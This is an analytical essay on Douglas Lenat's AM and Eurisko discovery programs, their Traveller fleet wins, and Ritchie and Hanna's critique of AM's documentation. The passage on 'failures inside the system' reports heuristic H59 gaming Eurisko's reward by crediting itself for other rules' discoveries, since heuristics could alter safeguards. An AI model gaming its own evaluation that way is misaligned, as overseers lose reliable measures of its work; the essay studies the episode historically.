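Eurisko found no powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. This result is the most relevant to AM's stall, which Lenat had originally attributed to a lack of such heuristics, and the new language was supposed to make them discoverable. Lenat suggests that mathematicians may have left little to find by such simple means, or that he had organized Eurisko's mathematical knowledge in too rigid and traditional a way. The second suggestion is hard to reconcile with his view that representation had helped most in elementary mathematics. Perhaps a representation can suit the discovery of concepts without suiting the discovery of rules about them, but then its success with concepts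 doesn't predict much about its success with rules.

Three of the new slots suggest that many of Eurisko's edits led nowhere, even in mathematics. If-Constant, If-Identity and If-Unchanged apply when a new function gives the same answer for every input, returns its input unchanged, or does the same as the function it came from. Lenat says the program needed these slots because new functions so often turned out to be close to one of these cases.

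If closeness to Lisp were what mattered, Lisp programming should have been the ideal field. Lenat described 200 common Lisp functions as concepts (he also calls them "units"), along with about half of Eurisko's own functions. Eurisko soon conjectured that EQ, the quick test that works on atoms, is a special case of EQUAL, the test for whole lists. Following a heuristic, it put an EQ test in front of EQUAL to see whether that would save time. It did, but only because of a small bug in that version of Lisp.

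Eurisko then went through its own code replacing EQUAL with EQ. Occasionally this improved the code, but most of the replacements were bugs, because two separate lists with the same items are EQUAL without being EQ. Replacing EQ with EQUAL was mostly useless. The program derived two sensible rules from the exercise. The first was to use EQ instead of EQUAL where possible, to save time. The second was to delete conditions joined by AND, the kind of edit that had given AM its test for equal length, only where their order makes no difference. For example, a function may check that X is a list before inspecting its first item, and deleting the check causes an error.

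According to Lenat, Eurisko's program-writing succeeded only when it modified functions that he had coded as units. This is the closest his paper comes to a controlled comparison, because the form of the code differed while the language and the editing operations stayed the same. It supports the idea that small pieces with a known purpose are easier to edit, and it suggests that the tie between Lisp and the subject matters less than his account of AM implies. But Lenat gives no counts, he chose which functions to describe, and the functions coded as units may have been simpler to begin with.

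### Chips and simulated animals

Eurisko's chip work concerned three-dimensional circuits, in which layers of components are stacked. Lenat's group gave the program a small language for building devices, with verbs such as Abut, which places two regions side by side, and nouns such as regions of silicon with different impurities. Eurisko quickly produced two standard components, the MOSFET transistor and the silicon diode. Lenat's explanation is that both were short sentences in the language. This applies his argument about brevity to a field unrelated to Lisp, and it is good evidence that short descriptions are easy to find. But it has the same weakness as the bags that AM started with, because people who already knew about transistors designed the language.

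James Gibbons, a Stanford professor who served as the project's expert, decided that this level of description was too low, and the group switched to describing paths of conduction. The group first ran systematic searches, and one of the circuits they found was a compact flip-flop, which stores one bit. When the group went back to heuristics, rules about symmetry almost immediately produced a device that computes the logical functions NAND and OR at the same time. The group made this device the basic building block of its chip designs.

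Not all of Eurisko's finds were practical. In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), the journalist George Johnson, who interviewed Lenat, describes a new memory cell. Lenat had written that the most efficient place to build it was the surface of a Möbius strip, a band with a half-twist.

These devices do not show that the slots had restored AM's hit rate, since only about one candidate in 500 was interesting.

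In a simulation of evolution, Eurisko mutated animals and let the fittest reproduce. It learned which changes tended to go together, for instance that animals did better with weaker defences if they also sensed predators from further away. One offspring combined thicker and whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears. Lenat reports, without giving figures, that the simulation progressed quickly under the heuristics but made almost no progress when mutation was random. This is one of the few cases in which he compares Eurisko with a version lacking some part of it. The comparison is better evidence for the heuristics than for the slots, because the animals were presumably represented the same way in both cases.

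### The Traveller fleets

Eurisko's best-known result came from the Trillion Credit Squadron contests of Traveller, a science-fiction game. Each player designs a fleet of warships on a budget of a trillion credits, and the fleets then fight. A ship has about 50 parameters, such as armour, fuel and weapons, many of them with around ten possible values, and a fleet can have up to 100 ships. Tactics matter little, so the fleet designs mostly decide the battle, which a computer can simulate from the rules.

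Lenat had never played the game. He added 146 concepts to Eurisko by hand, each about half a page long, covering the weapons, kinds of damage and rules of combat. The entry for the energy gun is dated 4 June 1981, a month before the first contest. He also gave the program a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one huge gun. This fleet was close to the one the game's designers had calculated to be best, and to those most entrants brought.

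Eurisko varied the number, size and equipment of the ships, threw out illegal fleets, and simulated battles between the rest. After each battle it compared the two fleets and wrote several general rules, each of which would have favoured the winner. It checked these rules against the record of earlier battles. If more than one survived, it built new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. The changes to the fleets were random at first, and later the rules guided them. Lenat says that this way of learning from examples was not new, and that its apparent power came from a representation that suited ship-design rules.

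The program soon favoured more, smaller ships with thicker armour. It lowered the worth of energy guns from 500 to 100 because a ship with enough armour was immune to them. While doing so, it wrote a rule that a weapon unable to hit at one of the two ranges is probably not worth buying in quantity. Lenat thought this was a good rule, although it did not describe the main problem with energy guns. The most general lesson was that the best choice is usually near an extreme but not at it. For example, the main ships in the winning fleet of 96 had an agility of 2, slightly above the minimum.

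Eurisko made one discovery by accident. In a simulated battle, a tiny, fast lifeboat was the only survivor on its side, and the enemy failed to hit it in round after round. Eurisko made such a ship a standard part of the fleet, and a general rule then led it to look for a ship that could destroy one. It found a slow, unarmoured ship with the best possible guidance computer and one enormous gun. This ship was useless against anything else.

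Lenat describes a typical battle of the 1981 contest:

| Exchanges of fire | Opponent's ships left | Eurisko's ships left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 96 |
| 1 | 15 | 81 |
| 2 | 11 | 70 |
| 4 | 1 | 46 |
| 5 | 0 | not given |

Eurisko's fleet lost more ships than it sank in nearly every exchange and still won, because it had so many. Most opponents resigned early. The last opponent had similar ships, and Lenat explained that if the battle went badly, Eurisko's lifeboat could hold the line as often as necessary while the damaged ships withdrew for repairs. The opponent did some calculations and gave up.

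The organizers changed the rules for 1982. A draft by Doug Housman, who ran tournament play, dated February 1982, survives among Lenat's computer files. *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982) proposes dropping repairs and giving every shot some chance of hitting any ship. Lenat told Johnson that the final rules came out only a week or so before the contest, too late for a fresh search, but that the general heuristics from 1981 still applied. The draft suggests that Lenat had known for months which way the rules might go. Eurisko used the rule about near-extremes to quickly design a ship with practically no defence. Most of the fleet was fast and unarmoured this time, and Eurisko won again. Lenat says the organizers then told him they would end the contests if he entered and won in 1983, and he stayed away.

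The fleets show that Eurisko could find strong designs that experienced players had missed, but there are three reasons for caution.

Eurisko's win depended partly on Lenat's own work. The program spent 1,300 hours of processor time on the game, and Johnson puts the number of simulated battles at about 10,000, or roughly eight minutes each. After every twelve hours or so of machine time, Lenat went through the results, deleted heuristics he considered wrong or undesirable, and raised the worth of those he liked. Over 1,300 hours, he would have done this about a hundred times. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and added that "neither party could have won alone." By his account, Eurisko produced all the unusual designs and recognized the value of most of them, while he saw the value of the rest and caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of time.

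People could also find such a design unaided. Lenat mentions that the runner-up in 1981 had a similar but less extreme fleet. The title was also not quite a national one, since Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025) counts three such contests that year, each with its own winner and no play-off. The evidence for 1982 is thinner. In *Eurisko and TCS*, a thread on a forum for Traveller players, Pete asked for a listing of the second fleet, and no reply provided one.

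Finally, most of Eurisko's findings were loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on the crew cuts it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 falls to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat acknowledges the loopholes and says his aim was to win the contest. He thought the program's lack of common sense had helped, because it had few preconceptions about good fleets.

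### Failures inside the system

Eurisko's results were more mixed when it worked on its own heuristics. In the heuristic H12, it changed an AND to an OR in the slot If-Potentially-Relevant, which belongs to the new language. The piece of code was small, its purpose was on record, and the edited rule ran without error. But the edit was useless, because If-Potentially-Relevant is only a quick filter before the real test, If-Truly-Relevant. A looser filter sends more cases to the real test, and if the strict filter already let through all the good cases, the extra ones all fail. H12 suggests that Lenat's remedy made edits well-formed without ensuring that they were good.

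Eurisko wrote several rules against repeating the mistake: never replace AND with OR in an If slot, never generalize an If-Potentially-Relevant slot, and never change the main connective in any slot. Since most were probably too sweeping, the program gave each rule only some chance of being obeyed and tracked its performance. The first rule and a variant of the second survived.

H59 was a more serious problem. It was one of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, and its worth rose to 999, almost the maximum. Lenat's group was excited but could not see what H59 was doing so well. They then found that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko rewarded heuristics for the value of their discoveries, so H59 gained credit for other rules' work. This kind of problem was hard to prevent because heuristics could change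 any of Eurisko's code, including safeguards. Lenat finally made a small part of the code impossible for them to change.

Better slots would not have stopped H59, because it wrote a legal entry, the name of a heuristic, in a slot meant for such names. The measure of worth failed because it relied on records that the heuristics could alter. Another synthesized rule was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and Eurisko should delete them. By luck, that rule was one of the first it deleted.

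Eurisko's attempts to rewrite its control code did worse still. Lenat had represented the main loop as concepts too, so that the program could improve it. The loop chooses a topic, then a task within it, then a heuristic for the task, and reviews what happened after each step. This representation helped Eurisko explain what it was doing, notice rules that ran too slowly and detect endless loops. But every change it made to the loop produced bugs. Lenat blames "an inadequate mastery of programming, of models of learning, and so on." Eurisko could edit the loop but didn't have an adequate account of how it worked or what would improve it.

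Another probable reason that edits to the control loop failed is the way Eurisko tests heuristics. It uses a heuristic for a while and keeps records of how well it works, and a bad heuristic does limited damage in the meantime. A faulty change to the loop can stop the testing and the record-keeping as well, so trial and error works much less well there. Whatever the reason, edits to the control code failed even though it was in the form that Lenat recommended, so the representation was not the only obstacle.

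### Several changes at once

The runs do not isolate the effect of the slots, because several other things changed between AM and Eurisko.

| Field | What people supplied | Machine time | How good results were recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM, mathematics | 115 concepts, some 240 heuristics | about 1 hour per run | worth scores, then Lenat |
| Eurisko, mathematics | AM's set-theory concepts, 50 condensed heuristics, faster algorithms | about 500 hours | worth scores, then human inspection |
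| Eurisko, fleets | 146 concepts, a starting fleet | 1,300 hours | simulated battles, then Lenat |
| Eurisko, chips | a device language, later a new level of description | over 10,000 hours | known functions and costs, with Gibbons as expert |

Any of these differences could account for part of Eurisko's success. With more machine time, a program can succeed even if few of its attempts are useful. People also added knowledge in every field, and some of it is hard to separate from the representation. When Lenat gave Eurisko a slot for a weapon's chance of hitting at short range, he was choosing a representation and also supplying the knowledge that range matters.

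The Traveller result is particularly weak evidence for the slot language, because a fleet design is largely a table of numbers. Changing a number gives another fleet, and the game's rules filter out the illegal ones, so any program that varied the numbers could have searched fleets this easily, with or without slots for heuristics. The slots may have mattered for the design rules that guided the search, as Lenat claims. To test this, he would have had to run the same search with the design rules in their old form and again without them. A third run, without his daily culling, would have shown how much the culling contributed. Lenat published none of these comparisons. Others may now be able to attempt them, since White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the code turned up in Stanford's archives and that a user has run it almost unchanged.

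The quality of the tests available in each field would explain the pattern of results about as well as representation does. In Traveller, the simulator determines which fleet wins. In chip design, the program can work out what a device computes and compare its size or speed with known devices. Heuristics have no comparable test, only a worth based on what they seem to have produced, and this is where the problem with H59 arose. Lenat himself requires a field in which a program can run its own experiments. He notes in the companion paper that such a program can never get beyond its simulator, so one that learned physics from a Newtonian simulator could only rediscover Newton. This limitation did not matter in Traveller, because the rules of the game defined everything there was to explore.

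### Lenat and Feigenbaum on missing knowledge

By 1987 Lenat had a third explanation, which he published with Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped create the first expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) argue in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* that AM and Eurisko had enough methods but started with too little knowledge. They compare the programs to a campfire that goes out because it is too small and too far from the trees to start a blaze. Their general principle is that a learner who knows little should not expect to learn much quickly, and they write that this "ultimately doomed" both programs.

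The missing knowledge was what Lenat and Feigenbaum call consensus reality, the facts that everyone takes for granted, such as that water flows downhill. People fall back on these facts when their expertise runs out, and draw analogies from them. Lenat had expected processor time to be Eurisko's limit, and had hoped it would be the need for new representations. After running the program for several thousand hours, he concluded that it needed a large part of consensus reality from the start. He and Feigenbaum estimated that supplying this would take fewer than a million entries, about 200 person-years of work and $50 million. Lenat was already directing an attempt to do this, the Cyc project.

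Their best evidence supports a narrower claim, that specific knowledge can greatly reduce a search. It comes from Dendral, a program Feigenbaum had helped to build, which worked out the structure of molecules from measurements. One chemical formula had 42,867,912 conceivable structures. Rules about chemical bonds cut the number to 14,715,814, and rules for reading a mass spectrum cut it to 1,284,792. Basic chemistry reduced it to 1,074,648, and rules for nuclear magnetic resonance, another kind of measurement, left one. All of this knowledge is about chemistry, so the example is not evidence about common sense.

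Lenat and Feigenbaum support the broader claim mainly with evidence from language. To understand "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York", for example, a reader has to know that statues do not fly. They admit that their evidence for breadth is weaker than their evidence for specific knowledge. For AM and Eurisko, they cite Lenat's experience of the runs, but no run in which either program was given more general knowledge and then did better. They also draw a graph in which the rate of discovery rises with the amount already known, and place both programs at its flat left-hand end. The graph is a hypothesis and contains no measurements.

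The explanation is plausible for some of what Eurisko lacked. Lenat had noted in 1983 that people draw on many metaphors when they name and extend new ideas, while his programs mostly merged old names. It is less clear how everyday facts would have helped the search for heuristics in number theory, and the paper does not explain this. Lenat and Feigenbaum also define knowledge very broadly, counting representations, methods and heuristics among the kinds that make a system competent. By that definition, almost any failure would confirm the third explanation, and Lenat's two earlier explanations become special cases of it.

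According to Johnson's article, Lenat said that AM's share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to under 10% as the program stalled, and that adding some new heuristics by hand raised it slightly. These heuristics were specialized rules, not common knowledge, so the experiment does not directly test the 1987 explanation. It is, however, the only reported case of Lenat giving a stalled program more knowledge and measuring the effect. The Traveller contests, Eurisko's clearest success, count against the 1987 explanation, because Lenat had considered the absence of common sense an advantage there.

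## Ritchie and Hanna's check of AM's claims against its documentation

Lenat's explanations all depend on his own account of what AM was and how it reached its results. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna checked that account in *AM: a case study in AI methodology* (1984). Without running AM, they compared Lenat's claims about the program with the details he had published, looking for contradictions and gaps.

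Ritchie and Hanna could draw on the appendices to Lenat's thesis, which list the starting concepts, 242 heuristics in English, and logs of AM at work. Lenat also printed the Lisp code for the concepts Compose and Osets, but for most of the rest, readers had to guess from the English what the Lisp did. Colleagues at Stanford could use AM itself, but White_Flame notes that Lenat's papers avoided implementation details.

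Ritchie and Hanna used AM to make a general point about research in artificial intelligence, which they saw as a young field with no agreed way of working. They criticized a habit they called "look-ma-no-hands", a phrase borrowed from John McCarthy, in which a researcher writes a large program, gets one or two impressive printouts, and publishes papers announcing the fact. They called this "theoretically sterile" because it develops no principles that other people can use.

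They thought the habit had since changed, creating a new problem. Researchers now published a theory of how their program worked, but the theory did not always match the program, and some writers played down or hid the mismatch. Because the program worked, the theory looked confirmed, and nobody tested it in any other way. Their abstract describes AM's techniques as "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". They criticize Lenat for obscurity without implying that he invented his results.

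Lenat had seen the critique by October 1982, when he drafted a reply. He looked through AM's code again to write it and said the code sent shivers down his spine. He strongly agreed with the critics' moral and wished only that they had dissected someone else's program. In the draft, he answered many of their points one by one.

### The agenda loop

Ritchie and Hanna found printed heuristics that did not fit the simple loop that Lenat had called AM's whole control structure. Some have conditions beginning "After trying to", which depend on what AM has already done on the current task, but the loop Lenat described keeps no such record. Others seemed to be part of the control code.

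Lenat's answer described several additional mechanisms. When AM started a task, it gathered the relevant rules, ran them in order, and then ran them all a second time. It kept a detailed trace of its work, so a rule could, for example, act only if no other rule had found anything. The rules that suggested new tasks were in one long list, and AM ran the whole list whenever the priority of the top task fell below a slowly changing threshold. Another rule kept AM working on the subject it was already exploring.

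Lenat maintained that he had reported the control structure correctly and that only the rules were complicated. This is a fair reply about the trace, since keeping notes on a task is part of carrying it out. But the order of the rules affects what they do. Suppose one rule tries random pairs of lists, and a fallback rule acts only when nothing has turned up yet. The fallback acts if AM runs it first, when the trace is empty, but it may do nothing if AM runs it second, because the other rule may have left examples in the trace. Someone who rebuilt AM from the printed rules in a different order could therefore get a program that behaves differently.

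The threshold is harder to reconcile with Lenat's description of "the whole control structure" because it does not belong to any task, and the description does not mention it. The threshold determines when AM stops working through its agenda and looks for something new to do. If it were 300, AM would carry on with a task rated 408, but if the best task left were rated 260, AM would run all the suggestion rules first. AM's best tasks presumably got worse as it stalled, so the threshold would have mattered most at that stage.

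### The heuristics as printed

Many of the objections concern the appendix of heuristics. Lenat accepted several of these objections, and wrote that Ritchie and Hanna were right where they had guessed how the Lisp version worked. The table gives some of the differences he confirmed. "Coalesce" turns a two-input function into a one-input function by using the same input twice, as when AM made doubling out of addition.

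| In the thesis | In the program, according to Lenat |
|---|---|
| Rules for finding new entries appear under Coalesce as a whole | They belonged to the Examples slot of Coalesce |
| Rules for judging interest are a separate kind of rule | They were separate in the program too, but he should have made them rules for filling in the Worth slot |
| Many rules lack their opening condition | The code had the condition; he cut it to avoid repeating a heading 242 times |
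| Rules that suggest tasks have a fixed place | Their place changed from month to month, from parts of slots to slots to a separate list |
| 242 or 243 separate rules | About 150 pieces of code, some of them very large |

The first three differences affect only the description. AM would have found the same primes whether Lenat filed a rule under Coalesce or under one of its slots. Lenat argued that the critics' correct guesses showed the thesis was not too sloppy. He was right on these points, since a careful reader could work out the answer.

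The changing location of the suggestion rules is more awkward, because it means AM was a series of programs. Lenat was altering it while he collected results, so a description of one month's version may not fit the run that produced a particular result.

Lenat explained that he often had about three rules for producing examples of something, wrote them as one lump of code, and listed them separately in the appendix. A reader of the appendix would suppose that AM could use each rule, and the programmer could remove it, independently of the rest. In the program, the smallest piece that could be used or removed separately could be a long function that did several jobs, and the printed rules would not show the order of those jobs or any information they shared.

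Some of the printed rules also contain terms that Lenat does not define. Rule 218 applies when two expressions are "structurally similar", and rule 129 replaces one value with another "very similar" one. Lisp needs an exact test to run such a rule, and the choice of test would affect what AM does next. For example, AM made two versions of Equal, one by deleting the CAR test and the other by deleting the CDR test. They differ in only one line, so a test that counted matching lines would classify them as similar, and AM might look for links between them. A test based on which pairs of lists they accept would not, because one compares lengths and the other compares first items, so AM would leave them apart.

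Ritchie and Hanna's objection therefore bears on Lenat's claim that a few hundred rules of thumb were enough to guide the invention of worthwhile concepts. If the instruction "look for similar expressions" hides a clever procedure for finding the right ones, much of the discovery may take place in that procedure, and the heuristic only names it. Ritchie and Hanna could not show that this had happened, but if it did, the printed rules cannot support Lenat's claim.

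### The step to the natural numbers

The same difficulty affects the most important step in AM's best run, the move from equal length to numbers, for which CANONIZE had to write a new Lisp function. Writing a function is harder than deleting a line from one, and the thesis is least clear about how AM wrote code. Lenat called some of this code a "hack", which raises the suspicion that he built a special device to get AM to a result he wanted.

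Lenat denied this in his draft reply. He said he had used the word for knowledge about how to write code in Interlisp, the dialect of Lisp in which he wrote AM, and not for anything specific to mathematics or to AM's behaviour. He regretted the choice of word. AM had begun as a thesis under Cordell Green on automatic programming, the study of programs that write programs. Lenat wrote that the obscure passages were "at the heart of why and how AM worked". In his view, a fundamental source of AM's power was its ability to write tiny Lisp programs and test them on examples. He referred readers to two papers he had written in 1975.

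The answer is a plausible defence against the charge of a special trick, because the method that AM followed to reach bags of Ts would work for some other relations too. If the loose relation had been "has the same members, ignoring order and repeats", AM's tests would have shown that the items matter but their order and repeats do not, so the standard form would have been a set with its items unchanged. CANONIZE as described is therefore a general method, at least for relations that ignore some feature of a list.

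But Lenat appears to have prepared part of the route. CANONIZE relied on a comment that an earlier heuristic had left in the code when it removed the CAR test. AM could not read ordinary English, so Lenat must have written CANONIZE to recognize that comment. He may have had good general reasons for making his rules leave such comments. Still, the two rules are less independent than their separate entries on a printed list suggest. AM never used CANONIZE again, so the log has no second case to show how generally the rules worked together.

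If, as Lenat answered, writing and testing small programs was a fundamental source of AM's power, then his thesis is least clear about what mattered most. This is close to what Ritchie and Hanna had claimed.

### The person at the terminal

Ritchie and Hanna also pointed to rule 2, which raises the priority of any task involving something the user has recently mentioned. This lets the user influence AM without giving it an order. It would explain why renaming Same-size counted in favor of the task that led to numbers.

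The effect of a mention depends on the rating that AM attaches to it. The task in Lenat's worked example has a priority of 408. If the user's mention were one of its two weakest reasons, rated 200, the priority without it would be 388, and the task would lose its place only to a rival rated between 388 and 408. If the mention were the strongest reason, rated 500, the priority without it would be 260. The task might then wait a long time, and AM would give it 26 seconds of computing instead of 41. The effect of a name can thus range from nothing to a change in the direction of the whole run, and judging it would require the ratings of all the competing tasks.

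Rule 2 doesn't undermine every discovery equally. AM had already raised the worth of numbers with two divisors when the user called them Primes, so the name can't have caused the rise, and the evidence that AM picked out primes is fairly strong. The evidence is weaker for Same-size, which the user named before AM took the step that made it important.

Lenat acknowledged the problem in *Evaluating AM* (1978), a version of a chapter of his thesis, where he allows that his choice of heuristics or the user's guidance might unconsciously lead AM to an idea. He also counted cooperation between user and program as an advantage. He writes in the thesis that AM found no mathematics new to mankind purely on its own, and that a person working with AM could sometimes do better research than either alone. As an earlier example he cites SAM, a theorem-proving program whose builders noticed that one of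 its intermediate results was a significant theorem about lattices, a kind of ordered structure.

The SAM case is a good argument for using such programs, but it is less helpful for explaining AM because it shifts part of the credit to the person reading the output. If Lenat pointed out each promising concept he recognized, he gave AM a little of a mathematician's judgement each time. The share of winners among AM's new concepts, about one in eight, would then measure his taste as well as AM's search.

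### What Lenat meant by "discovery"

As defined in a note in the thesis, AM discovers a concept if it recognizes the concept as distinct, for instance by writing a definition of it, and decides that the concept is worth investigating. The decision can be based on the interesting way the concept arose or on surprising early results. "New" means new to AM.

The definition is clear, and a reader can apply it without knowing any mathematics. AM meets both conditions for numbers because it defined bags of Ts and then investigated them. The definition does not require AM to connect bags of Ts with the numbers people use for counting.

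By the same definition, however, AM also discovered its failures. Lenat writes that AM forgot uninteresting ideas, kept mildly interesting ones as entries in another concept's slot, and gave full status as a concept only to very interesting ones. The "real losers", about a third of the new concepts, had full status, so AM had judged them very interesting and was wrong by Lenat's standards. (The figure leaves out good ideas that AM may have thrown away, which nobody counted.)

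Most readers would take "AM discovered prime numbers" to mean more than the definition does. They would probably suppose that AM could tell that primes were a better idea than the composition of composition with itself. AM did rate some concepts above others, and it rated primes highly. But Lenat chose the short list of famous discoveries from the things AM rated highly, so the list is little evidence of how well AM chose. In *Evaluating AM*, he asks whether one should judge such a program by its results, by the quality of the path to them, or by the distance it covered from its starting point. Ritchie and Hanna's objections matter most for the last two, because a reader can see "primes" on the printout but can't assess the path, or the distance AM covered by itself, without knowing what the rules contained.

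### The published reply

The critique appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in August 1984, directly before Lenat and Brown's longer article in the same issue on why the programs appeared to work. Lenat and Brown use part of that article to reply. They sort the difficulties Ritchie and Hanna found into four categories, and call omitted heuristics the most serious and miscommunications the most common.

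Miscommunications are cases where the program was sound but the text misled its readers, such as headings that did not match how the rules were stored. If most of the objections are of this kind, most of them do not affect AM's results. The detailed answers in Lenat's draft partly support this.

Omitted heuristics are rules that AM had but the thesis did not list. Admitting to them is a large concession, because Lenat's case for AM depends on readers being able to inspect the rules. He claimed to have excluded any rule that could guide AM in only one situation, but readers can check that claim only for the printed rules. A sceptic would especially want to see any rule that helped with a single discovery. The omitted rules may not have included one, but readers cannot rule it out from the printed list.

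Lenat's draft divides the critique differently, into small questions, five broader problems, and the plea for better standards of reporting. He expected to settle most of the small questions and most of the broader problems, and he did not try to answer the plea because he agreed with it. By his own account, then, some questions about AM stayed open, and he was the person best placed to answer them. In recent decades, he told people who asked for the programs that he had not kept a copy.

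Lenat had heard a similar complaint in January 1981, when Bobrow, a colleague at Xerox in Palo Alto, commented on his draft paper about heuristics. In *Your Paper on Heuristics*, Bobrow (1981) told him that it "reads like an ARPA proposal rather than a report of technical results". ARPA was the American defence agency that had paid for AM. Bobrow thought the paper contained so much advertising that its results were hard to make out. His note concerns a different paper, so it is not evidence about AM, but Bobrow knew the work and was thanked in Lenat's thesis.

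### Consequences for the representation explanation

Lenat's 1982 draft already attributes AM's power to writing and testing tiny Lisp programs, which is a central part of the representation explanation. So he was using the idea to answer critics as well as to explain why heuristics had been hard to discover. He may well have believed it for good reasons, but the mechanism he now put forward was in the same part of the program that Ritchie and Hanna had complained was obscure.

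This makes it hard to check the argument's first premise, that AM worked by editing short pieces of Lisp. Finding out how often it did so would mean sorting its discoveries by the rule that produced each. The log contains some of this information, but the sorted list would have gaps wherever AM used an omitted rule, and it would be unreliable wherever a printed rule stood for part of a larger piece of code. Better documentation would also have let others settle how much of Lenat and Dietterich's disagreement about mutation was only about terminology.

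Dietterich also complained that nobody had done the follow-up studies that could explain AM's successes and failures. Ritchie and Hanna's critique suggests one reason, that researchers would first have had to work out what the program consisted of.

Lenat confirmed that AM had about 150 pieces of code, some very large, and this detail does support the representation explanation. His later argument that heuristics were too long to edit fits this code much better than it fits the rules in the thesis, which are mostly a sentence or two long.

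But the same detail also supports a simpler account, in which heuristics were hard to edit because Lenat chose to run several of them together in the code, not because Lisp is far from the subject of heuristics. He wrote that researchers had learned from AM and MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing infections that stored its knowledge as separate rules, why rules should be separate in the code as well as on paper. Eurisko's small slots followed that lesson, so its improvement over AM could have come from tidier programming, which would have helped in any language.

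The objections weaken the explanation of AM's success more than the reports of its stall. Lenat had good reason to present the successes well, but no obvious reason to invent a decline. Evidence of the stall also does not depend on someone recognizing a famous result in the printout. The documents leave uncertain how much of the early success needs explaining, and how much of it came from Lisp, from unlisted rules or from the user. Attributing nearly all of it to Lisp assumes that the unlisted rules and the user contributed little.

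Eurisko is harder to check than AM. According to White_Flame, Lenat kept its code to himself, and he published nothing like the long appendices in his AM thesis. Ritchie and Hanna could find gaps in the account of AM because there was so much of it. A similar check of Eurisko would have had less to compare, so the lack of a comparable published list of discrepancies doesn't count in its favour.

In *Learning from AM*, a paper for a conference in Glasgow, Ritchie (1991) observes that very little work had built on AM's apparent breakthrough. He asks why the program had seemed so astonishing and why other people found it difficult to replicate or extend. He and Hanna had led readers to expect few successors to a program whose theory nobody had stated clearly. Ritchie published a book chapter under the same title in 1994.

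If AM worked because elementary mathematics happens to suit Lisp, as Lenat and Brown argue, even a perfectly documented AM would have been hard to extend to other subjects. The two accounts differ on how easily AM's arithmetic could be reproduced. On Lenat and Brown's account, someone with the full rules should be able to do it quite easily, because the good concepts lie close to the starting ones. If the unpublished parts mattered, a program built from the thesis alone should struggle even with arithmetic.

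Researchers can now also look at AM's code, in the files that white-flame took from Stanford's archive for *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*. In principle, they can count the rules, find the ones that the thesis omits, and see what "structurally similar" meant. White_Flame describes the code as dense and often without comments, and thinks it may be complete. But the files date from about a year after the thesis, and Lenat had moved rules around from month to month. A rule that is in the files but not in the thesis could have been left out of the thesis in 1976 or added to the program in 1977. To find out which, researchers would have to run the program and compare its log with the printed one.

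## Experiments on AM and on search without its heuristics

Ritchie and Hanna had only documents to work with, but Lenat could change part of AM, run it again, and compare the outcome with a normal run. He made about ten such changes while writing his thesis, at first as a break from the writing. Lenat calls the experiments few and quite incomplete. He thinks AM is too ad hoc for exact numbers to mean much, so most of the outcomes he gives are rough comparisons. He doesn't say how often he repeated any run.

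### Worths and the order of tasks

Lenat chose the worths of AM's starting concepts by hand, from 100 to 600. Many AI programs worked only if their builders had tuned such numbers carefully, and he wanted to show that AM was less dependent on tuning. He ran AM with all 115 worths set to 200, roughly their average. In other runs he changed the way AM picked its next task.

| What Lenat changed | Time to each major discovery |
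|---|---|
| All starting worths at 200 | about 3 times the usual, with the delay shrinking during the run |
| The same, but AM could not alter those 115 worths | longer than usual, with the delay again shrinking |
| Every worth fixed at 200, including those of new concepts | about 5 times the usual, with the delay growing |
| Next task picked at random from the top 20 | about 3 times the usual |
| Top task and a random task in turn | less than twice the usual |
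| Next task picked at random from the whole agenda, no task ever discarded, starting worths at 200 | at least 100 times the usual |

When all concepts started with equal worths, AM made the same major discoveries in the same order. It wandered for long periods between them, especially at the beginning, but once on a productive line it continued as usual. By the end of a run of about a thousand tasks, many worths were close to their normal values, because AM raises a concept's worth when it finds something interesting about that concept. Lenat concluded that worths guide AM only when there is no specific reason to choose one task over another.

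When AM picked from its top 20 tasks, it worked on average on about its tenth-best task, but it slowed down only by a factor of three. One reason is that AM gives low-priority tasks less computing time, so the average task took 15 seconds instead of 30. Lenat minded the loss of continuity more than the loss of speed, as AM dropped subjects in the middle and came back to them a dozen tasks later. Even when AM took the best task every other time, he found it almost as unpleasant to watch, and he comments that people regard doing something silly half the time as much worse than being half as productive. AM's log reads like the work of someone with a plan, but these runs suggest that a reader may give the plan too much credit, since AM still made big discoveries without it, though more slowly.

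The last run in the table went much worse. The agenda grew to about 500 tasks, and AM quickly created new concepts, most of them losers. Lenat writes that, by a subjective measure, AM's intelligence "totally collapsed". AM therefore needed some way to choose among its tasks, though a rough one was enough. AM still had its heuristics in this run, and they proposed every task on the agenda and carried out each one AM picked.

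Lenat also replaced AM's formula for task priority with 100 points per reason, up to 1,000, regardless of how good the reasons were. A task with four poor reasons scored 400 and so ranked above a task with one excellent reason, which scored 100. He expected little difference, but this ranking led AM to start with more daring tasks than usual and then lose direction. It never chose a "check examples of" task, since those had only one or two reasons each. In the best run, AM had defined the numbers with two divisors while checking examples of Divisors, so this version would have lost its usual route to primes. The ratings that Lenat wrote into each heuristic evidently carried information that AM needed.

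### Concepts taken out and put in

AM reached numbers by loosening Equal, the test for identical lists. Lenat removed Equal to see whether the program would find another way, but it never rebuilt equality or arrived at a test for length. In that run it produced many dull results about sets, bags and lists, and many compositions that led nowhere. Removing Equal may have disrupted two steps on the way to numbers, because AM makes Same-size out of Equal and CANONIZE then uses Equal as its strict predicate.

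AM's later discoveries were less fragile. It had four routes to multiplication and a second route to primes. AM found that numbers are sums of smaller numbers, and its analogy between addition and multiplication suggested that they are also products of smaller numbers. Some are not, and a heuristic led AM to collect these exceptions, which are the primes. Lenat compares AM's progress to a chain with several strands and a few weak spots, such as the discovery of numbers. That weak spot came before all of the arithmetic, which is hard to reconcile with any account in which AM was almost certain to succeed.

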